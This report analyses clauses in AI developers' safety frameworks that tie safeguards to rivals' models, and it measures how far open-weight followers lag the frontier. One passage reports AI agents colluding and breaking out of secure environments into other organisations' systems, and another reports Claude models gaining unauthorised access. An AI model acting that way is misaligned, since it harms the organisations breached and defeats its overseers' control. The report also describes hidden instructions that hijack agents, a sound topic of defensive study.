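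An open-weight model removes much of this difficulty, because a competitor can test it directly, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. So a leader could most easily use a clause like OpenAI's after a follower had released open weights, but the leader would still have to show that the follower's model had reached the High level.

OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the other developer to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. But the requirement offers little protection if the other developer's safeguards hardly work, because almost any filter would then satisfy it. In that case, the condition that matters is that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and Williams and colleagues note that a company would first have to define "meaningful." In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be misusers, when 90 percent would use an existing model anyway, dropping the safeguards on a second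 model raised the expected number of crimes from 9 to 10, an increase of 11 percent. If 99 percent would use the existing model, the number would rise from 9.9 to 10, or about 1 percent. OpenAI would have to decide whether either increase was acceptable, and would first need to know what share of misusers would switch to the existing model.

### Google DeepMind's clause on security

Google DeepMind's first policy, from 2024, didn't refer to competitors' models in this way. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the policy's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about protecting weights from theft. The company may adjust its recommended level of security if a model's capabilities aren't "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. It may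 also do so if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The EU's code of practice for AI developers has a similar security provision.

Limiting the comparison to security makes it easier to defend, since criminals have less reason to steal a model if they can download a similar one. But a thief who takes the weights gets all of the model's capabilities. If a Google model matched the best open-weight model at hacking but was well ahead of it in biology, weaker security would expose the biological capability too. The comparison can therefore justify lower security only if it covers every dangerous capability.

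Google DeepMind also claimed more broadly that some measures effectively reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. This claim is too strong for misuse, since one company's safeguards still stop people who don't switch to another model. Google DeepMind's security provision also has fewer conditions than OpenAI's clause. The provision itself doesn't require a public announcement or security that remains better than a competitor's.

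### Rivals as part of the threshold

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, whether a model counts as dangerous depends partly on what other models can do. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta identified. Meta explained that this means the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

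Read literally, the test exempts almost every follower. If someone could carry out an attack with an existing model, a new model of equal strength isn't essential to the attack, however dangerous it is. The test also exempts two developers who release equally dangerous models on the same day. Each can say that the attack would be possible with the other's model, so neither model reaches the threshold, even though the attack would be impossible if neither had been released. Meta has since issued the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so this wording may no longer be its policy.

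Microsoft's February 2025 framework gives rivals less weight. To decide whether a model has a dangerous capability and at what level, the company considers how much the model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. This baseline shifts as new tools and models are released, but it is only one part of a broader assessment that also covers safeguards and conditions in society, and the wording doesn't explicitly mention competitors' closed models.

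Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, is harder to interpret. Its thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concern material "uplift", or added ability, beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues say that existing tools might include other AI models. Heron, the invented model from the earlier trial, adds 35 percentage points over search engines and similar aids but nothing over the best competing model. Amazon could therefore classify it as dangerous or harmless under the same policy, depending on whether "existing tools" includes competing models.

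### What does a follower propose for itself?

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues wrote it as recommendations to developers, not as promises by Z.ai. The top tier, for releases that exceed the closed frontier, has the strictest requirements, while the lowest tier, for releases well below that frontier, requires only a simplified evaluation. The framework doesn't specify how large a gap counts as "well below", so a developer a few months behind could argue for either the middle tier or the lowest one.

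The tiers also move with the frontier. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on a test of some dangerous skill, and an open-weight release scores 70. A year later, the best closed model scores 200 and a new open-weight release scores 140. A developer could put both releases in the lowest tier because each scores 70 percent of the frontier at the time. But a release that scored 140 in the first year would have exceeded the frontier and needed the strictest evaluation.

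Like Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the threshold for release should change. But they don't build this review into the tiers, which compare each release only with the closed models available at the time.

They also want open-weight models to face lower capability thresholds than closed ones, which is in some tension with a system that sets weaker requirements for releases below the closed frontier. If the same capability is more dangerous with open weights, an open-weight release somewhat below the best closed model could pose as much risk as that model, and the tiers don't account for this.

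Only the framework's red lines, which don't move with the frontier, keep the lowest tier from becoming an exemption. They work only if the developer can tell whether its model has crossed one, and a simplified evaluation may not show this. Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing, like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, a necessary step for releasing open weights. The most cautious way to combine these recommendations would be to use worst-case testing to check every model against the red lines first, and use the tiers only to decide what else it needs.

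Tse and colleagues recommend restricted or staged release for models whose risk is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. They cite GLM-5.3, whose staged release gave defenders about two weeks to prepare. Once the weights were public, the remaining risk was the same as if Z.ai had published them immediately.

### Has any developer used a competitor clause?

Williams and colleagues describe no case up to October 2025 of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI didn't need its clause to release gpt-oss earlier that year, because the model was below the High level and so had no High-level safeguards to relax.

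Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the expected harm from known misaligned behaviour in its models was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, although METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's case on both misaligned behaviour and automated R&D rested on low absolute risk, and a company that can make that case doesn't need to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous.

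Some comparisons with rivals would leave no public record. OpenAI has to announce any use of its clause on rivals, and Anthropic has to publish its analysis when it relies on marginal risk. Under policies like Meta's and Microsoft's, the company makes the comparison while deciding whether a model is dangerous at all. If it concludes from existing models that a new one is below the threshold, it never has to relax a safeguard or announce an exception.

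## When does one more weakly safeguarded model add risk?

Every competitor clause assumes that a model no more capable than its rivals adds little danger. Whether that is true depends on how the harm would happen. A criminal refused by one model may switch to another. But a person who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for the chatbot most likely to give it, and a model can escape its developer's control without a criminal's help.

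### Would misusers switch?

Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a company to copy a rival's weaker safeguards without raising the total risk of misuse. They assume that the two models are equally capable.

| Condition | Does it hold? | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers know about the riskier model | Questionable | Information about its dangerous abilities may not be public |
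| They can switch to it easily | Questionable | It may need more computing power or technical skill |
| Using both models gives no extra help | Unlikely | The models may have different strengths |

People who want to misuse AI may prefer a famous chatbot to an obscure one that would help them more. If the famous chatbot's developer weakens its safeguards to match the obscure one's, those people get help they would not have sought from the obscure one.

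Something similar happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in real photos or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results publicly. Other tools could already do this, but Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's output rose from 311,762 images in nine days to more than 4.4 million in the next nine, after Musk shared examples of its image editing. They estimate that at least 1.8 million of the later images sexualised women. By comparison, one of the largest forums for faked images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

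These figures leave out private use of the older tools, and some of Grok's users might have turned to those tools if Grok had refused. But a campaigner against online hate told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". Many of Grok's users had probably never looked for a specialist tool.

State-backed groups have more reason to look for alternatives when a model refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. The wider effort also used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

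Other groups kept using ChatGPT when switching would have been easy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write political posts. They had to disguise their location to get access, although they could have downloaded Chinese models for free. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT.

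Criminals also kept using Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. The attackers may have avoided the strictest safeguards without leaving Claude. But Anthropic can't observe attackers who switched to models running on their own machines, and GLM-5.3 became downloadable only at the end of this period.

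Some people who misuse AI combine models instead of choosing one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that this was becoming more common. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing tools intended to run on DeepSeek. Anthropic found that a user developing software to target air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude. These cases don't show how much the second model helped, but Williams and colleagues cite research suggesting that a combination can enable more harm than either model alone.

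### How many more crimes would succeed?

The table uses the same 1,000 would-be misusers, who each have a 1 percent chance of success. The first row repeats the earlier result, and each of the other rows changes one or two assumptions.

| Assumption | Successes if the follower keeps its safeguards | Successes if it drops them | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% would use the existing model | 9 | 10 | 1 |
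| Only 60% would use it | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 90% would use it, and publicity attracts 200 more misusers | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 90% would use it, and using both models raises the chance of success to 1.5% | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 100% would use it, and using both models raises the chance of success to 1.5% | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The last row shows that a second model can add risk even if every misuser would have used the first. Let p be the chance of success with one model and q the chance with both. If everyone uses both once the follower drops its safeguards, the number of added crimes is:

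N × (1 − u) × p + N × (q − p)

The first term counts successes by people who would not have used the existing model. The second counts the extra successes from combining the two models. With u at 90 percent, p at 1 percent and q at 1.5 percent, the first term is 1 and the second is 5. Better substitution reduces only the first term.

These changes can reverse the earlier conclusion that a follower at u = 90% could reasonably drop its safeguards, which imposed a burden equal to the harm from three crimes. If every misuser combines the two models, the safeguards prevent six crimes and are worth keeping. If only a share s of misusers do, the safeguards prevent 1 + 5s crimes, which exceeds three once s is above 40 percent.

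The calculation may overstate the benefit of safeguards, because it assumes they stop misusers from using the follower's model at all. A misuser might still get help from a well-guarded model by making requests that look harmless. Some of the gain from combining models would then exist whatever safeguards the follower used.

It may also leave out some of the harm, since it assumes every successful crime does the same damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effect of AI in nine scenarios by separating the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All four contributed to the increase in risk. The study compared attackers who had AI with attackers who had none, so it doesn't measure what a second model adds, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.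 But a follower that considers only whether attackers could switch would miss most of these factors.

### Accidents depend on how many people use the model

An accident here is harm from a model behaving in a way nobody intended. Williams and colleagues give harmful health advice and help with a suicide attempt as examples. They argue that the risk of accidents grows with the number of people exposed to a poorly safeguarded model.

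Suppose a developer behind the frontier has a model with 20 million users. With good safeguards, the model seriously harms one user in a million each year, and with weak ones it harms five in a million. Weakening the safeguards raises the number of people seriously harmed each year from 20 to 100, even if a rival with equally weak safeguards already exists.

Substitution matters somewhat here too, because strict safeguards might drive some users to the rival model. If 10 percent of users left, 18 million people would use the well-guarded model and 2 million the weakly guarded one. The expected number harmed would be 18 + 10 = 28, so dropping the safeguards would still add 72. The rival model would reduce the benefit of the follower's safeguards much more if most users were trying to avoid them, as criminals are.

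AI systems now have enough users for rare failures to matter. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading systems each week. The evidence for followers is less direct. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models have risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, but one download can serve thousands of people or none, so this doesn't show how many people use them. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue reached $105 million in 2025 after doubling every year since 2022, which suggests that more customers are paying for a follower's products.

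Some attacks also depend on which model ordinary users choose. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document, and someone else's AI agent reads and follows them. The attacker can't switch the victim to a model with weaker safeguards, so each person who adopts an easily hijacked agent is a new potential victim.

Followers differ widely on this measure. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, none of the publicly available attacks succeeded. Automated attacks tailored to the model took longer to succeed than against other open-weight models, but GLM-5.2 was still easier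 to hijack than the American closed models.

### Could another model increase the chance of losing control?

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't easily stop it. Williams and colleagues consider two models that each have a 1 percent chance of causing such an event. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one event is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

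The second model almost doubles the risk, though its capabilities are no greater than the first's. These figures are only illustrative.

The two chances may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods, and a flaw in a common method could affect both models. The general formula subtracts the probability that both fail, so that the overlap isn't counted twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

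Suppose two models each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and the second has a 50 percent chance of failing if the first does. The probability that both fail is then 0.5 percent, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 percent. That probability stays at 1 percent only if the two models would fail in exactly the same circumstances. Even then, people would have two failures to deal with at once.

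Similar recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic make it hard to treat the two companies' risks as entirely separate, though they don't prove a shared cause. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both companies had broken into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

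Interaction between models could raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. If two models together had a 0.5 percent chance of causing an event that neither would cause alone, the total could rise from about 2 to about 2.5 percent. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents all belonged to one developer, so the incident is only indirect evidence about how rival companies' models would behave.

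### Three judgments about a rival

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival must judge the rival's capability, the rival's safeguards and the effect of relaxing its own. Williams and colleagues explain how an error in any of these judgments can lead it to relax safeguards when it shouldn't.

A company may overestimate a rival's capability, especially if it relies on the rival's own claims. Z.ai described the coding ability of GLM-5.2 as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for Opus 4.8. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding test, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent. Private tests are more useful for this comparison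 because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

Weak safeguards can also make a rival model look more dangerous than it is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that safeguards didn't stop Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from attempting to develop exploits. But it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. A leading company that relaxed its safeguards to match Kimi K3's would make much greater capabilities available.

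**The rival's safeguards.** A company may underestimate them if it can't see them all or tests only part of the system. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, complained that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its protections against biological misuse, and that xAI had announced "filters" without explaining what they were. Outsiders can test a model directly, but different tests of the same model can give very different impressions:

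- CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
- CAISI also gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It never refused.
- On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models tested.

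A company that saw only the first result would think GLM-5.2 was well protected against hacking, but the second suggests it was poorly protected. CAISI ran the downloadable version on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. A competitor could therefore underestimate the hosted service's protection.

The difference between models is sometimes obvious. In NIST's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. But the result covers only one way of misusing a model.

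The effect of relaxing its own safeguards is the hardest for a company to judge because it depends on what people would do next. A company can count the requests it refuses, but it usually can't tell which of the users it refused then found another model, or whether they succeeded with it. Williams and colleagues add that a company may overestimate its own safeguards and underestimate its competitors', particularly under commercial pressure.

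A company has to get all three judgments right. If it had an 80 percent chance of being right on each, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51 percent of the time. The facts can also change after the decision. X restricted Grok's image tool to paying users on 8 January, eight days after the surge began, and later tightened the rules again. A competitor that had relaxed its own image safeguards to match Grok's would soon have had weaker safeguards than Grok.

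### What if anyone can download the rival's model?

Defenders of lighter duties can answer some of these objections well when the rival's model is famous, free and openly downloadable. Misusers have probably heard of it, and they don't need an account with its developer. Those who haven't heard of it may still find tools based on such models for sale. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, found underground forums advertising applications built on models without safety restrictions.

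Switching also gets easier. Running GLM-5.3 takes a powerful computer, but other companies may host an open-weight model and rent out access to it. The judgments about the rival become more reliable too, because outsiders can test the model directly and its developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already saved.

Stein-Perlman, who is critical of AI companies' safeguards, accepts much of this argument. He writes that to prevent misuse, a company only needs to make sure its model gives misusers no help beyond what they can get from models that are open-weight, weakly safeguarded or stolen. This standard is demanding, because a model that matches GLM-5.3's average score could still help a misuser if it is better at one part of the task, easier to use or cheaper to run.

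The reply is therefore most convincing for ordinary crimes by people with some technical skill, when the follower's model offers them nothing that the open-weight model lacks. A fraudster who already runs GLM-5.3 loses little if a near-identical model refuses to help. The reply is much weaker for engineered epidemics, because even a few extra misusers could matter enormously.

An open-weight rival justifies weaker safeguards against accidents only to the extent that the follower's users would otherwise have used that rival. It does not justify weaker safeguards against loss of control unless the two models would fail in the same circumstances. Williams and colleagues mention a similar argument from biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several others already have it. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, and a new one still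 needs its own protection against leaks.

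## How far behind the frontier are the followers?

A leading developer's safeguards do the most good until another developer offers the same capability, and the capability lag determines how long that takes. Recent estimates of the lag range from about two to ten months. Researchers test different skills and disagree about what counts as catching up.

### Computing a lag

To compute a lag, researchers take a follower's score on a test, find the earliest leading model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the formula for open-weight models:

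lag = D − T

Here D is the follower's release date, and T is the first date on which any closed model had reached the follower's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag between closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

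By 3 December, no developer had published a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown by 29 days to 93 days, or about three months. It will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better model, so the average lag over a whole period tends to be longer than the lags on release days.

The gap also depends on which followers one counts. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind the frontier by the same method.

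### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it put the average at four months.

For each day in that period, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted a follower as caught up if it scored higher than the leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Under this lenient standard, the lag was four months. It rose to six when they required the follower's best-estimate score to be higher than the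 leader's.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

All these estimates may be too low if followers tune their models to public tests. In 2026, researchers compared closed and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks. For a series of scores on each benchmark, they counted the months between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open-weight model to do so. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

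Some of that difference may come from the testing. Testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions private, and those servers sometimes degrade performance slightly. OpenAI also had access to some questions from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have inflated the closed models' scores. But Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore understate the lag.

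Experience with practical work supports this. Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) describe a trial in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*) found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

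### Hacking and biology

The British government's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills comes from two tests of one model, so the range is not a margin of error. In one test, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave GLM-5.2 and other models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from problems for people with little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

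On simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. A model may also stall because it plans badly, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so both estimates of the lag may be slightly too high.

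Epoch's estimate of the cyber lag looks longer, at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached it in October 2026 by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

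Much of the difference from AISI's figure comes from the date of measurement. Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the closed models as of October, but Z.ai had published the model's weights on 28 August. The lag was a little over four months if measured from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to the day the weights were published.

Evaluations by CAISI, a US government body, suggest longer lags in overall ability. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's later comparison of GLM-5.2 with a model from December 2025 implies a lag of about six months.

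None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 biology questions but didn't assess whether its answers were right. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give a rough indication of the gap in biology. The specially trained version matched o3, which was less than four months older, on some biology tests but not on most of the others. But OpenAI made both models, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a rival would catch up.

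### How can one model have several lags?

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest lag at release that yaroslavvb found for any leading open-weight model, but CAISI's estimate of that lag is almost four times as long.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (British tests) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (British tests) | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |
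| Overall ability (US government tests) | About 8 months | About 6 months |

Followers have usually caught up sooner in some skills than in others. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 57 points to Claude Fable 5's 60, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Yet in the joint British and American hacking evaluation, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

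A test can also be too easy to separate the models. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a browser component, they scored 21.4 and 57.2 percent. An index that gives a lot of weight to tests where models score near the maximum will make a follower look closer than it is.

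### What the lag leaves out

Most of these estimates start counting when a leading model reaches the public, although its developer may have had it for months. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also consider the case in which Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

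Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score on Raschka's index. Counting from mid-February would make the lag 289 days. But Amazon also needed some time between training Ergo and releasing it, so the gap between the two companies' internal capabilities was probably less than 289 days. If both companies waited equally long before release, that gap would be 175 days.

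A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better today's leading model is. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model from 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. A given lag represents a larger difference in ability when the frontier is moving faster.

Mozilla's figures make this concrete. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every d months, and followers are L months behind, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

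2^(L/d)

With a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as a follower can. If the frontier's doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would raise that factor to about 2.8.

A follower's model can still be harmful. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

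The estimates also compare today's best follower with an older leader, so they don't show when followers will match today's leader. AISI makes this point about its own figures, which cover a period of rapid progress up to February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and it did not assume that open-weight models would match them after the same delay.

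### Closed followers

A developer can be behind the frontier and still keep its weights private. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart, it scored 166 on Epoch's general index, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. Google was therefore at least six weeks behind at that level of ability. The delay would be about four weeks if counted from 30 September, when Google gave selected partners access. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were ahead of both, at 169.

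Google was at the frontier in February. In Epoch AI's data from May, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that month, scored 156.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February, scored 155.9 and 155.3. A company can fall behind the frontier and regain most of the lost ground within eight months.

Other closed developers show how much the lag varies:

- Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April 2026, about two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had released models with slightly higher scores.
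- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 at the end of March, almost eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.

Differences of a point or less are well within the uncertainty of these scores, so the lags are rough estimates. But a closed model can be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released three weeks after Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored higher, at 151.6.

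### How do followers catch up?

A follower usually needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability than the leader did. OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, which scores 126 on Epoch's index. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek released the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 and took about a sixth as many calculations to train (3.3 × 10²⁴).

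A more recent pair of models shows an even larger difference. xAI used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for Grok 4, which scored 147 in July 2025. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, and xAI may have used far more computing power than it needed, so the usual difference is probably smaller.

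Running a model has become cheaper too. AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on the hacking tasks that both always solved. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

Part of the saving in training comes from better methods, many of which developers publish. Before releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot described a new way to connect a model's layers. In its experiments, a model built this way took 20 percent less computing power to train than a standard model that performed equally well. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes Kimi K3's strength to scaling up familiar ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, rather than to a single breakthrough.

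Followers can also work out an advance that the leader hasn't fully explained. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, its own reasoning model, 130 days later. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing power while they answer. DeepSeek therefore had a working example and public research to start from.

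Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can save much of the work of producing good training examples. Cloutier and colleagues cite it as one reason why a leader's methods don't stay secret, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain Kimi K3's weak results in hacking. It could have this effect because American models often refuse to write exploits, which would leave a follower with few examples to copy. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking skills. Uneven scores are much weaker evidence than the training estimates and published experiments that support the other two explanations.

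### Is the lag shrinking?

The followers' lag has probably shortened in coding and in some kinds of hacking, but there is no reliable trend in the lag in general ability. The apparent trend depends heavily on which test and which dates a researcher uses.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a June 2026 analysis by the company Doubleword, found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. But the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while it grew moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

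Cloutier and colleagues see a clearer decline. They divide the history of language models into three eras, defined by larger models, then by reasoning, and now by agents that carry out long tasks. Open-weight models took more than a year to match an early leader in the first era, 8.5 months in the second and 4.8 months in the third. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
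|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
| Matching an early leader of the era | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8 months (agents) |
| British cyber tests | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |

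The claim that the time halves is based on only three eras, and it depends on which model is chosen as the leader in each. In the current era, open-weight models took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 but six months to pass GPT-5.2, which had scored higher on the same tests.

The steep fall in the lag on the Artificial Analysis index is also doubtful. It starts from DeepSeek-V3, which matched a model 9.8 months older on that index but was only about three and a half months behind in Epoch AI's October 2025 data. yaroslavvb scored old models on the difficult tests of 2026, and acknowledges that this makes the order of the weakest models unreliable. The researchers who compared 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and had grown since.

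The cyber figures are better evidence of a decline, because AISI used similar tests in both years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the general gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, though it relied on other organisations' data.

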